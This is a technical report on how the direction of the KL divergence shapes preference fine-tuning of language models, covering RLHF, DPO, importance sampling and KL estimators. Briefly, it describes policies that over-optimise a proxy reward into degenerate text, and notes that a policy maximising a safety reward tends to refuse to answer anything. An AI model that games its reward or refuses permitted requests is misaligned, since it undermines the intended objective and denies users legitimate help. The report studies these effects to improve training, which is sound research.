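# Reverse and Forward KL in Preference Fine-Tuning: When Training Needs Samples from the Model Itself

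## What is being optimised in preference fine-tuning?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of good answers. Developers then adjust it using judgements about which of two answers is better, since people often find it easier to compare answers than to write ideal ones. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied to pretrained language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) started from the same objective and derived DPO, a method that needs no reinforcement learning.

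RLHF uses new responses that the model generates throughout training, while DPO uses a fixed set of responses collected and labelled beforehand. Researchers disagree about why generating new responses during training might be worthwhile. One argument starts from a term in the objective that both methods share, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence has two directions, and the objective uses the one that averages over responses from the model being trained.

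### Policies and preference pairs

A prompt, written x, is the text a model receives. A response, y, is the text it produces, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. In much of the theory, the situation is instead the prompt, and the entire response is one action.

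Here π is the policy being trained. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model, normally one already trained on example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). π usually starts as a copy of π_ref.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), for example, the prompts are Reddit posts and the responses are summaries. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips because he has a first date at the beach the next day. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date ever, that they will cycle there, and that he is a bit nervous. A labeller reads the post and two such summaries and picks the better one. This produces a preference pair, consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.

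People do not choose consistently. On a subset of these comparisons the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and that the gap between two rewards sets the odds of a choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

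Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Suppose one summary has reward 1.5 and the other 0.5. The exponentials are 4.48 and 1.65, so the model predicts that the first wins with probability 4.48/6.13, or 73%. A gap of 3 between the rewards would give 95%, and a gap of zero would give 50%. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. The assumption rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data*.

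Nobody observes r directly. In RLHF, developers estimate it by training a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. The training loss on one pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred summary one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

### The objective and its penalty

With a reward model in hand, one could train the policy simply for the highest average score. The standard objective subtracts a penalty from that score:

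J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

E_π is the average over prompts and over the responses that π itself generates, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. For any two distributions P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Swapping the two changes the value and also changes whose samples the average runs over:

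Reverse KL: KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Forward KL: KL(π_ref‖π) = E_ref[log(π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x))]

A KL divergence is called "reverse" when the trained policy is its first argument, as it is in the penalty in J. Estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the current policy, while estimating the forward KL requires only samples from the reference.

Since both terms of J are averages over the policy's own responses, they merge into one adjusted reward, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Ziegler and colleagues used this quantity as the reward in their reinforcement learning. If a response is twenty times more likely under the policy than under the reference, the penalty is β · log 20, or about 3β. With the β of 0.1 that they used for news summaries, that is about 0.3 points of reward. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm turns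 the penalty into a sum over tokens. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end of the response.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the term keeps the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid". When they trained without it, using a sentiment classifier as the reward, a model meant to continue a story cheerfully wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Later RLHF systems kept the penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), on OpenAI's InstructGPT, uses a per-token penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

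Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the "gold" reward) in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained policies against the proxies. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of KL(π‖π_initial), a and b are fitted constants, and b depends on the size of the proxy.

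More labels of the same kind do not fully solve the problem, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025). A reward model simplifies human judgement, so the version that best fits the SFT model's responses is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's, even with unlimited data from the SFT model.

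The KL penalty may not be the best protection, however. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the policy reached the same gold reward at a given KL from its starting point with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Straying from the data is still dangerous, but the finding is a reason for caution about crediting the penalty with more than limiting how far the policy moves.

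The penalty's second purpose is to keep responses varied. A policy that maximises reward alone gives the highest-scoring response every time. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example that a policy maximising a safety reward tends to refuse to answer anything. Stiennon and colleagues likewise say that the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output.

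This penalised objective is used mainly in training on preferences. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that several 2026 recipes for reasoning models and agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Many such systems get their reward from a program that checks the answer, which is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

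### The target policy

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Fix a prompt. Dividing J by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Writing r/β as log exp(r/β) folds everything into one logarithm:

E_π[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

This looks like a KL divergence from π to the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function:

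Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The rescaled denominator is a proper distribution, the target policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the reference and the reward but not on π, so training can affect only the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π*. Multiplying back by −β gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*) for each prompt. The penalty is therefore a reverse KL towards the reference, and maximising the whole objective is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL towards the target.

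Lambert describes π* as a reference "tilted" by the reward. A toy prompt with only three possible responses shows the tilt:

| Response | Reference | Reward | Target, β = 5 | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 5 the target barely differs from the reference, and with β = 0.5 it puts two thirds of its probability on the best response. At β = 1 a policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 10 = 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The unchanged reference scores 0.50, and the target scores 0.77. If the target is treated as the trained policy, the reverse KL between it and the reference at β = 1 is 0.30, and the forward KL is 0.27.

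Nobody can fill in such a table for a real language model. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, so there were more than 10^112 possible responses, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. They could approximate the target's reward by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting each by exp(r/β), but policies further from the starting model required impractically many samples. RLHF therefore moves the policy towards π* by trial and error.

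### From the target policy to the DPO loss

DPO avoids Z(x) by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of the equation for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is thus β times the log of how much likelier the target makes it than the reference does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) appears in both:

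r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = β log(π*(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π*(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) − β log Z(x)

The two β log Z(x) terms cancel. For the toy prompt with β = 1, the log-ratio is log(0.343/0.10) = 1.23 for response C and log(0.279/0.60) = −0.77 for response A. Their difference is 2.00, which equals the gap between the two rewards, and we can compute it without summing over responses.

The last step puts the trainable policy π in the place of the unknown π* and asks for the policy under which the labellers' recorded choices are most probable. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs in the dataset D:

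L_DPO(π) = −E_D[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))]

This loss is the same as the reward-model loss, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward network's output. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They also prove that the substitution loses no generality. If the reference gives every response some probability, each reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, and these constants don't change the predicted choices or the target policy.

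The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The size of the push is β · σ(implicit reward of y⁻ − implicit reward of y⁺), so pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly count for more. At the start, when π equals π_ref, all implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets the same weight. Early tests by Rafailov and colleagues suggested that the weighting matters, since the language model could degenerate without it. The preferred response does not necessarily become more likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss can improve while both responses lose probability, provided that the rejected one falls by the larger factor. Song and colleagues cite several studies that observed both probabilities falling under DPO.

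The DPO loss contains no average over π. Its derivation uses the reverse KL, but β and the reference policy are all that remain of that term in the loss. The algebra guarantees that the target policy fits a true set of Bradley–Terry preferences, but it doesn't guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs reaches that policy.

### Two procedures for one objective

The online procedure has two stages after supervised fine-tuning. In the first, the SFT model generates pairs of responses, people label them, and developers fit the reward model to the labels. In the second, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty and updates the policy. The cycle then repeats with the new policy. The second stage requires reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, so no gradient can pass from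 the score back through the sampled words. The algorithm instead makes responses more likely when they score better than expected. The usual algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in one update. A PPO run typically involves four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value network that predicts the expected score. It also requires many sampled responses. Ziegler and colleagues used two million per run, compared with at most 60,000 human labels.

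DPO replaces both stages with one. Developers take the labelled pairs, compute the probability of each response under the policy and under the reference, and minimise the loss as in ordinary supervised learning. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from the same course, implements the loss in four lines of code. In the textbook version, the reference policy generates the responses in the pairs, but many developers reuse public datasets of responses generated by another model. When the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise making a reference by first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which brings the reference's distribution closer to that of the data.

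Authors use "online" and "offline" in different senses. Song and colleagues call PPO online because the policy generates responses during training. Xiong and colleagues speak of "offline PPO" when the reward model is learned from a fixed dataset, because no new human judgements are added. Zhao and colleagues use "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe who wrote the training responses, and "online" and "offline" to describe whether the data are still growing or fixed. This report follows Song and colleagues in calling a method online if the current policy writes responses during training, regardless of who or what judges them.

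### Three uses of on-policy samples

A response that the current policy has just written is an on-policy sample, and it can serve three purposes at very different prices.

A response sampled from the policy can help measure the reverse KL. This requires no label or score, only the response's probability under the policy and under the reference. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), a method by Song and colleagues, uses samples only for this purpose. It trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and draws unlabelled samples from the policy to control the reverse KL. Generating these samples takes computing time.

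A reward model trained on the old data can also score the sample. Standard PPO does this, and uses the same response for the KL penalty. The scores extend the old judgements to new text but add no new human feedback, so their quality depends on how well the reward model generalises to text unlike its training data.

Alternatively, a person or a stronger model can compare the sample with another and give a new preference label. These labels add information that the original dataset did not contain, about the responses the policy currently produces. Ziegler and colleagues tried the most demanding form of this, in which labellers judged the policy's latest responses while training ran. The system paused whenever too few labels had arrived, and they retrained the reward model 19 times. They found the software hard to debug and label quality hard to control, and recommended collecting labels in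 large batches between training runs, which Stiennon and colleagues did the following year.

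## Which direction of the KL needs samples from the model being trained?

The reverse KL is an average over responses from the policy, the model being trained, while the forward KL is an average over responses from the reference model. The direct way to estimate each is to sample from the model it averages over. Each can also be estimated indirectly from the other model's samples, but only while the two models are close.

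### Evaluating the two divergences

The log-ratio for a single response is easy to compute by running both models over the text and subtracting one log-probability from the other. The average over responses is hard to compute, so in practice one estimates it from a sample.

A toy prompt with three possible responses makes the difference concrete. The figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

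| Response | π_ref | π | log(π/π_ref) | Part of the reverse KL | Part of the forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.15 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.20 | −0.90 | −0.18 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.91 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 1.62 | 0.66 |

Training has moved half of the policy's probability onto response C, which the reference produces 1% of the time. C's term in the reverse KL is larger than the total, because the other terms sum to a negative number. C contributes almost nothing to the forward KL.

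Averaging log(π/π_ref) over 100 responses from the policy estimates the reverse KL with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.23. Averaging log(π_ref/π) over 100 responses from the reference estimates the forward KL with a standard error of 0.05. If log(π/π_ref) is averaged over reference responses instead, the result converges to −0.66, the negative of the forward KL, so a larger sample doesn't bring it closer to the reverse KL.

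### Reference samples with importance weights

One can correct for having sampled from the wrong model by weighting each response. For any quantity g(y),

E_π[g(y)] = Σ_y π(y) g(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y)) · g(y) = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y)) · g(y)]

This is importance sampling, with the density ratio π/π_ref as the importance weight. The identity holds whenever the reference gives nonzero probability to everything the policy can produce. Setting g to log(π/π_ref) gives an unbiased (correct on average) estimate of the reverse KL from reference responses alone.

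In the example the weights are 0.6 for A, 0.41 for B and 50 for C. Each A or B in the sample therefore contributes about −0.3 to the sum, and each C contributes 196. The estimate depends almost entirely on how many times C turns up among the 100 responses:

| Times C appears | Probability | Estimate of the reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | about −0.34 |
| 1 | 37% | about 1.62 |
| 2 | 18% | about 3.58 |
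| 3 or more | 8% | 5.5 or higher |

The standard error is 1.95, compared with 0.23 with samples from the policy. It would take about 7,200 reference responses to match the precision of 100 policy responses. A sample without C also looks more accurate than it is. All its terms lie between −0.31 and −0.37, so the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.003 for an estimate that is wrong by nearly 2. Here the error is easy to detect because the estimate is negative, and a KL divergence cannot be. A similar error in an estimate of some other average, such as the expected reward, might go unnoticed.

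In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) worked out how many samples importance sampling needs in general. If the log-ratio of responses from the target distribution stays close to its average, a sample of about exp(KL(π‖π_ref)) is both necessary and sufficient. The exponent is the reverse KL. One of their examples compares two binomial distributions, which can be pictured as runs of coin flips. Suppose the samples come from 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.37 nats per flip, or 37 for the whole run, so the required sample size is about 10^16 runs. The older approach, which bases the sample size on the variance of the estimate, gives about 3 × 10^21.

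The toy prompt shows why the condition on the log-ratio matters. There, 100 reference responses are too few, even though the threshold exp(1.62) is only about 5, because the log-ratio isn't close to its average of 1.62 for any response. The full theorem accounts for this by adjusting the required sample size up or down according to the log-ratio's typical fluctuation. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also notes that Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a more precise result than the single threshold in their abstract.

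Long responses are more like the coin flips, since their log-ratio is a sum over many tokens. Song and colleagues measured reverse KLs of 27 to 69 nats for summarisation models after preference training. The number of reference responses needed is e raised to these values, or between 5 × 10^11 and 10^30. This assumes the models' log-ratios are concentrated, but the numbers are so large that even a substantial error in that assumption would hardly matter.

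With importance weighting, reference samples are therefore sufficient in principle, but they are useless when the ratio is large. Early in training, the policy is still close to the reference, so the weights are all near one and the method works well. PPO relies on the same fact to make several updates on one batch, since the batch comes from a policy only slightly older than the current one.

One can also estimate the forward KL from the policy's responses by weighting them by π_ref/π. In the example, the largest weight is 2.45, so 100 policy responses give a standard error of 0.09, not much worse than the 0.05 from reference responses. A substitute sample is adequate if it doesn't miss responses that matter to the estimate. Here the policy covers every response, but the reference rarely produces C.

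### Optimising them

Training requires the gradient of the divergence, which is the direction of parameter change that increases the divergence fastest. The derivation uses two identities, ∇π = π · ∇log π and E_π[∇log π] = 0. The second holds because probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero.

For the reverse KL, the policy appears both as the weight in the sum and inside the logarithm, so the product rule gives two terms:

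∇KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y ∇π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + Σ_y π(y) · ∇log π(y)

The second term is zero. Rewriting ∇π in the first gives

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[∇log π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

For the forward KL, the weights belong to the fixed reference, so only the logarithm contributes:

∇KL(π_ref‖π) = −E_ref[∇log π(y)]

Minimising the forward KL is thus the same as supervised fine-tuning on responses sampled from the reference. It doesn't require the reference's probabilities, and one stored set of responses can be used for the whole run. Minimising the reverse KL requires responses sampled from the policy and their probabilities under both models. Every update changes the policy, so stored responses gradually go out of date.

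For the toy prompt, suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total). The gradient of the reverse KL with respect to the three scores is (−0.64, −0.50, 1.14), and that of the forward KL is (−0.20, −0.29, 0.49). Gradient descent subtracts these numbers, so both lower the score of C and raise the other two, but in different proportions. The forward gradient for each score is π − π_ref, which can never exceed one in size, while the reverse gradient grows with the log-ratio.

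### Estimators that measure well and differentiate badly

Even with samples from the right model, there are several ways to estimate the reverse KL. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described three that are now standard, all for samples from π:

- k1 = log(π/π_ref)
- k2 = ½ · (log(π/π_ref))²
- k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

The first estimator, k1, applies the definition of the KL directly. It is unbiased but noisy, and it is negative for every response that the policy makes less likely than the reference does, although the KL itself is never negative. The second is never negative, and it is accurate when the two distributions are close, because its average then matches the KL up to second order. The third adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This doesn't change the mean, because π_ref/π averages exactly one under the policy. It usually reduces the noise, and it keeps every value at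 or above zero because log z is never greater than z − 1.

Schulman tested the estimators k1, k2 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was only 0.2% in that case, but it rose to 25% when the true divergence was 0.5. k3 was the best of the three for measuring the divergence.

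Training is a different matter. It is tempting to put one of these estimates into the loss function and let the software differentiate it. Automatic differentiation, however, treats the sampled responses as fixed, whereas the KL also changes because the policy starts to produce different responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, state the general rule for any quantity f that depends on the response and on the parameters:

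∇E_π[f] = E_π[f · ∇log π] + E_π[∇f]

Differentiating the estimate gives only the second term. For k1, that term is E_π[∇log π], which is zero. The penalty appears in the code and training logs, but on average it has no effect on the policy. For k3, the term is E_π[(1 − π_ref/π) · ∇log π]. The first part again averages to zero, and the ratio in the second part acts as an importance weight that turns an average over π into one over π_ref. The result is −E_ref[∇log π], the gradient of the forward KL. For k2, the term is E_π[log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π], which is the gradient of the reverse KL.

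For the toy prompt, the three estimators behave as follows with samples from the policy:

| Estimator | Mean (true value 1.62) | Standard deviation | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.62 | 2.29 | (0, 0, 0) |
| k2 | 3.95 | 3.71 | (−0.64, −0.50, 1.14) |
| k3 | 1.62 | 1.32 | (−0.20, −0.29, 0.49) |

The estimator with by far the worst value is the only one with the right gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) report these results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, where "reverse" refers to the opposite direction from this report. They point out the mistake in open-source training libraries and in the published pseudocode of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which puts k3 directly in the loss. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, so it needs no value network.

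Tang and Munos also tested how much the error matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a very weak penalty (β = 0.001). The differentiated k3 and the correct gradient gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence, probably because the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two KLs to be nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model whose distribution was initially far from its own. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, but the differentiated k3 made little progress.

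The standard fix is to treat the log-ratio as a constant and multiply it by ∇log π. PPO-style training does this when it subtracts the penalty from the reward, and HyPO does it on its unlabelled samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) instead multiplies k3 by the ratio of π to a frozen copy of itself. This ratio always equals one, so the value of k3 stays the same, but the ratio's gradient supplies the missing term.

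Some estimators cannot safely be moved from the loss to the reward. Putting an estimator in the reward supplies only the first term of the general rule. For k1 this is the whole gradient, but for k3 it is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. When the policy is near the reference, the two nearly cancel, leaving almost no penalty. Further away, the subtracted part pushes the policy away from responses typical of the reference. This may explain what Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, observed when they trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward and was unstable at several penalty strengths with k1 in the loss. It was stable with k3 in the loss and with k1 in the reward. The last of these, the only unbiased arrangement of the four, also produced better models, on mathematics and on science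 questions outside the training task.

All of this assumes that the samples come from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues note that GRPO's samples come from a slightly older version and that its KL term lacks the importance weight needed to correct for this. The problem is worse when the formulas are applied to offline data. PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 doesn't estimate either KL on tokens from any source other than the current policy. On reference responses to the toy prompt, k3 averages 0.38, while the two KLs are 1.62 and 0.66.

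### The reward term also needs the policy's samples

If the forward KL needs only reference samples, one might hope to make the whole of preference fine-tuning offline by changing the direction of the penalty. It would not work, because the expected reward, E_π[r], is itself an average over the policy's responses. With a forward-KL penalty and only reference samples, the gradient of the objective is

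E_ref[(π/π_ref) · r · ∇log π] + β · E_ref[∇log π]

The reward still needs an importance weight, even though the penalty no longer does. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula with the same structure for samples from an earlier policy. Suppose that in the toy example C has a reward of 1 and the other two responses have a reward of 0. The policy's true expected reward is 0.5. With 100 reference responses, the estimate is 0 in the 37% of cases where C never appears, and a reward of 0 does not look suspicious. Online training with a forward-KL penalty would still have to generate responses to obtain rewards, so it would save no sampling.

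A different change does allow training on other models' responses. In the formula behind DPO, r − β log(π*/π_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt, where π* is the target policy. One can therefore train the policy π by minimising the squared distance between r − β log(π/π_ref) and a constant for each prompt. The gradient of this loss points in the same direction as that of the original objective only when the samples come from the policy, but the target policy brings the loss to zero on samples from any source. Tang and Munos trace this to the squared log-ratio in k2, which they describe as the only penalty that leaves the optimal policy unchanged when the samples come from another model. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) develops a family of losses from the same idea.

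DPO's loss also needs no samples from the policy. But if response C almost never appears in the data, the data provide almost no direct information about how much probability the policy should put on C.

### The source of the text and the direction of the KL

So far a response has been a single choice. Because a language model writes it token by token, the KL between two models splits into a sum over tokens:

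KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t))]

Here y_<t is the prefix, the part of the response before token t. The forward KL splits the same way, except that the prefixes come from the reference and each inner KL has its arguments swapped.

The inner divergences need no sampling, because both models supply their complete next-token distributions. At any prefix, one can sum the terms over the vocabulary for either direction of the KL. This sum takes a lot of memory, since typical vocabularies have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, according to Zhang and Ba. To reduce the memory needed, they compute the sum exactly for the most likely tokens and sample from the rest. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* addresses the noise of plain sampling with a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces part of the randomness with an exact average. But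 an exact sum over the next token does not determine where the prefixes come from.

That makes two separate choices, with four combinations:

| | Prefixes from the reference | Prefixes from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL at each token | The forward KL of whole responses | A hybrid |
| Reverse KL at each token | A hybrid | The reverse KL of whole responses |

In a two-token example, the reference starts with "Yes" 99% of the time and "No" 1% of the time, while the policy starts with each half the time. Their second-token distributions are the same after "Yes" but differ by a reverse KL of 3 nats after "No". This difference adds 1.5 nats to the average when the first token is sampled from the policy, but only 0.03 nats when it is sampled from the reference, even though both averages use the reverse KL at each token. Using the reverse KL at each token is therefore no substitute for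 sampling from the policy.

The opposite hybrid is common in distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher serves as the reference. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) proposed a method with separate settings for the share of training text that the student generates and the divergence used at each token. Their teacher had about 3 billion parameters and their students had between 77 million and 800 million. When the students generated all the training text, they improved over the starting model by 2.1 times as much as with the usual distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

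In those results, the loss for summarisation and arithmetic was the forward KL at each token. A model can therefore benefit from training on its own text even when the loss has no reverse KL in it, so some benefits of on-policy sampling may not come from the direction of the divergence. The comparison with preference fine-tuning is imperfect, because a teacher is a better model that gives detailed feedback on each new token, whereas the reference in RLHF is usually the model from which training started.

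Evidence on which direction to use at each token is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) kept the student's prefixes and the reverse KL, and added a forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain. On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised by about 5 percentage points the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter student solved in at least one of eight attempts. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on instruction following, where it beat the plain reverse KL with a GPT-2 student but did worse with TinyLLaMA and Qwen3 students.

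Zhang and Ba compared the two directions in reinforcement learning by training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine. The policy generated all the prefixes, and the reference was a moving average of the policy's recent versions. Average accuracy on seven datasets was 42.3% with the forward KL and 36.4% with the reverse KL. Adding a term that kept the policy's choices varied raised the reverse-KL result to 42.5%. Forward-KL regularisation is therefore compatible with online sampling.

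Sampling the prefixes from the policy still doesn't guarantee the full reverse-KL gradient. Each token also changes which prefixes come later, so the gradient at one token should include the log-ratios of all the tokens after it. Most token-by-token losses leave those later log-ratios out. In the two-token example, such a loss would include how much more likely the policy is than the reference to produce "No", but not the 3 nats of disagreement between them after "No". *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing terms to GRPO. In its main large-model experiment, the model trained this way solved more mathematics problems within 16 attempts and drifted less from the reference. The method adds the terms after GRPO has normalised its rewards, because subtracting a penalty beforehand would distort the objective. Shah and colleagues' advice to put k1 in the reward,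 which they tested without that normalisation, may therefore not apply to GRPO.

Tang and Munos also found that the full gradient reduced the divergence faster in their distillation experiment. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level version for long reasoning, where the later terms add up over thousands of tokens. In their search experiment, a method with the full penalty averaged 10.6%, compared with 34.8% for GRPO with a token-level penalty and the same kind of moving reference. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gap cannot all be attributed to the penalty. A more accurate gradient of the reverse KL helps reduce that divergence, but it won't necessarily produce a better model.

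## How does the direction of the KL change the model that results?

Preference fine-tuning involves two KL divergences, and each can be reverse or forward. One is the penalty, which measures how far the policy is from the reference. The other measures how far the policy is from the target policy, and training as a whole reduces it. Changing the penalty's direction changes which policy is optimal, whereas changing the direction of the KL to the target only changes how training approaches the optimum. In that second case, the resulting model differs only if training doesn't reach the optimum. The labels "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" describe the KL to the target, although people often apply them to the penalty.

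### Two ways of fitting the target policy

For each prompt, the RLHF objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π‖π*), where π* is the target policy. RLHF is therefore a reverse-KL projection, and its optimum is the policy with the smallest reverse KL to the target among those the network can represent. At β = 0.1, a policy that scores 0.2 below the best possible value has a reverse KL to the target of 2 nats.

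The forward projection minimises KL(π*‖π) instead, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on responses from the target. Sampling from the target is impractical, but the target is just the reference multiplied by exp(r/β)/Z, so weighted reference responses can stand in for its samples:

E_π*[log π(y|x)] = E_ref[(exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)) · log π(y|x)]

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) follows this recipe. The reference generates responses, a reward model scores them, and the policy trains on all of them with weights proportional to exp(r/β). Filtering is a cruder version that gives responses scoring above a threshold a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) interpret STaR and RAFT this way, since both fine-tune a model on its own high-scoring responses.

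Filtering also changes the target to the reference model's distribution restricted to accepted responses. Suppose the reference model produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 49% and 1%, and the filter rejects only A. The new target is 98% B and 2% C, no matter how much better C is than B.

The idea that the two kinds of training approach the same optimum from opposite directions predates RLHF for chatbots. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (2019) described maximum-likelihood training on successful attempts as the forward KL and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning as the reverse KL. It used the forward direction to collect a more varied set of successes, and performance improved notably. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) both build a target distribution over a group of sampled responses and fit the policy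 to it. The first does this to approximate the forward projection for reasoning models, and the second derives the gradients for both directions. Such a target covers only the sampled group, so it doesn't directly train the policy to produce a good response that wasn't sampled.

### What a forward-KL penalty would do

Changing the penalty to the forward KL gives a different objective:

J_fwd(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_ref‖π)

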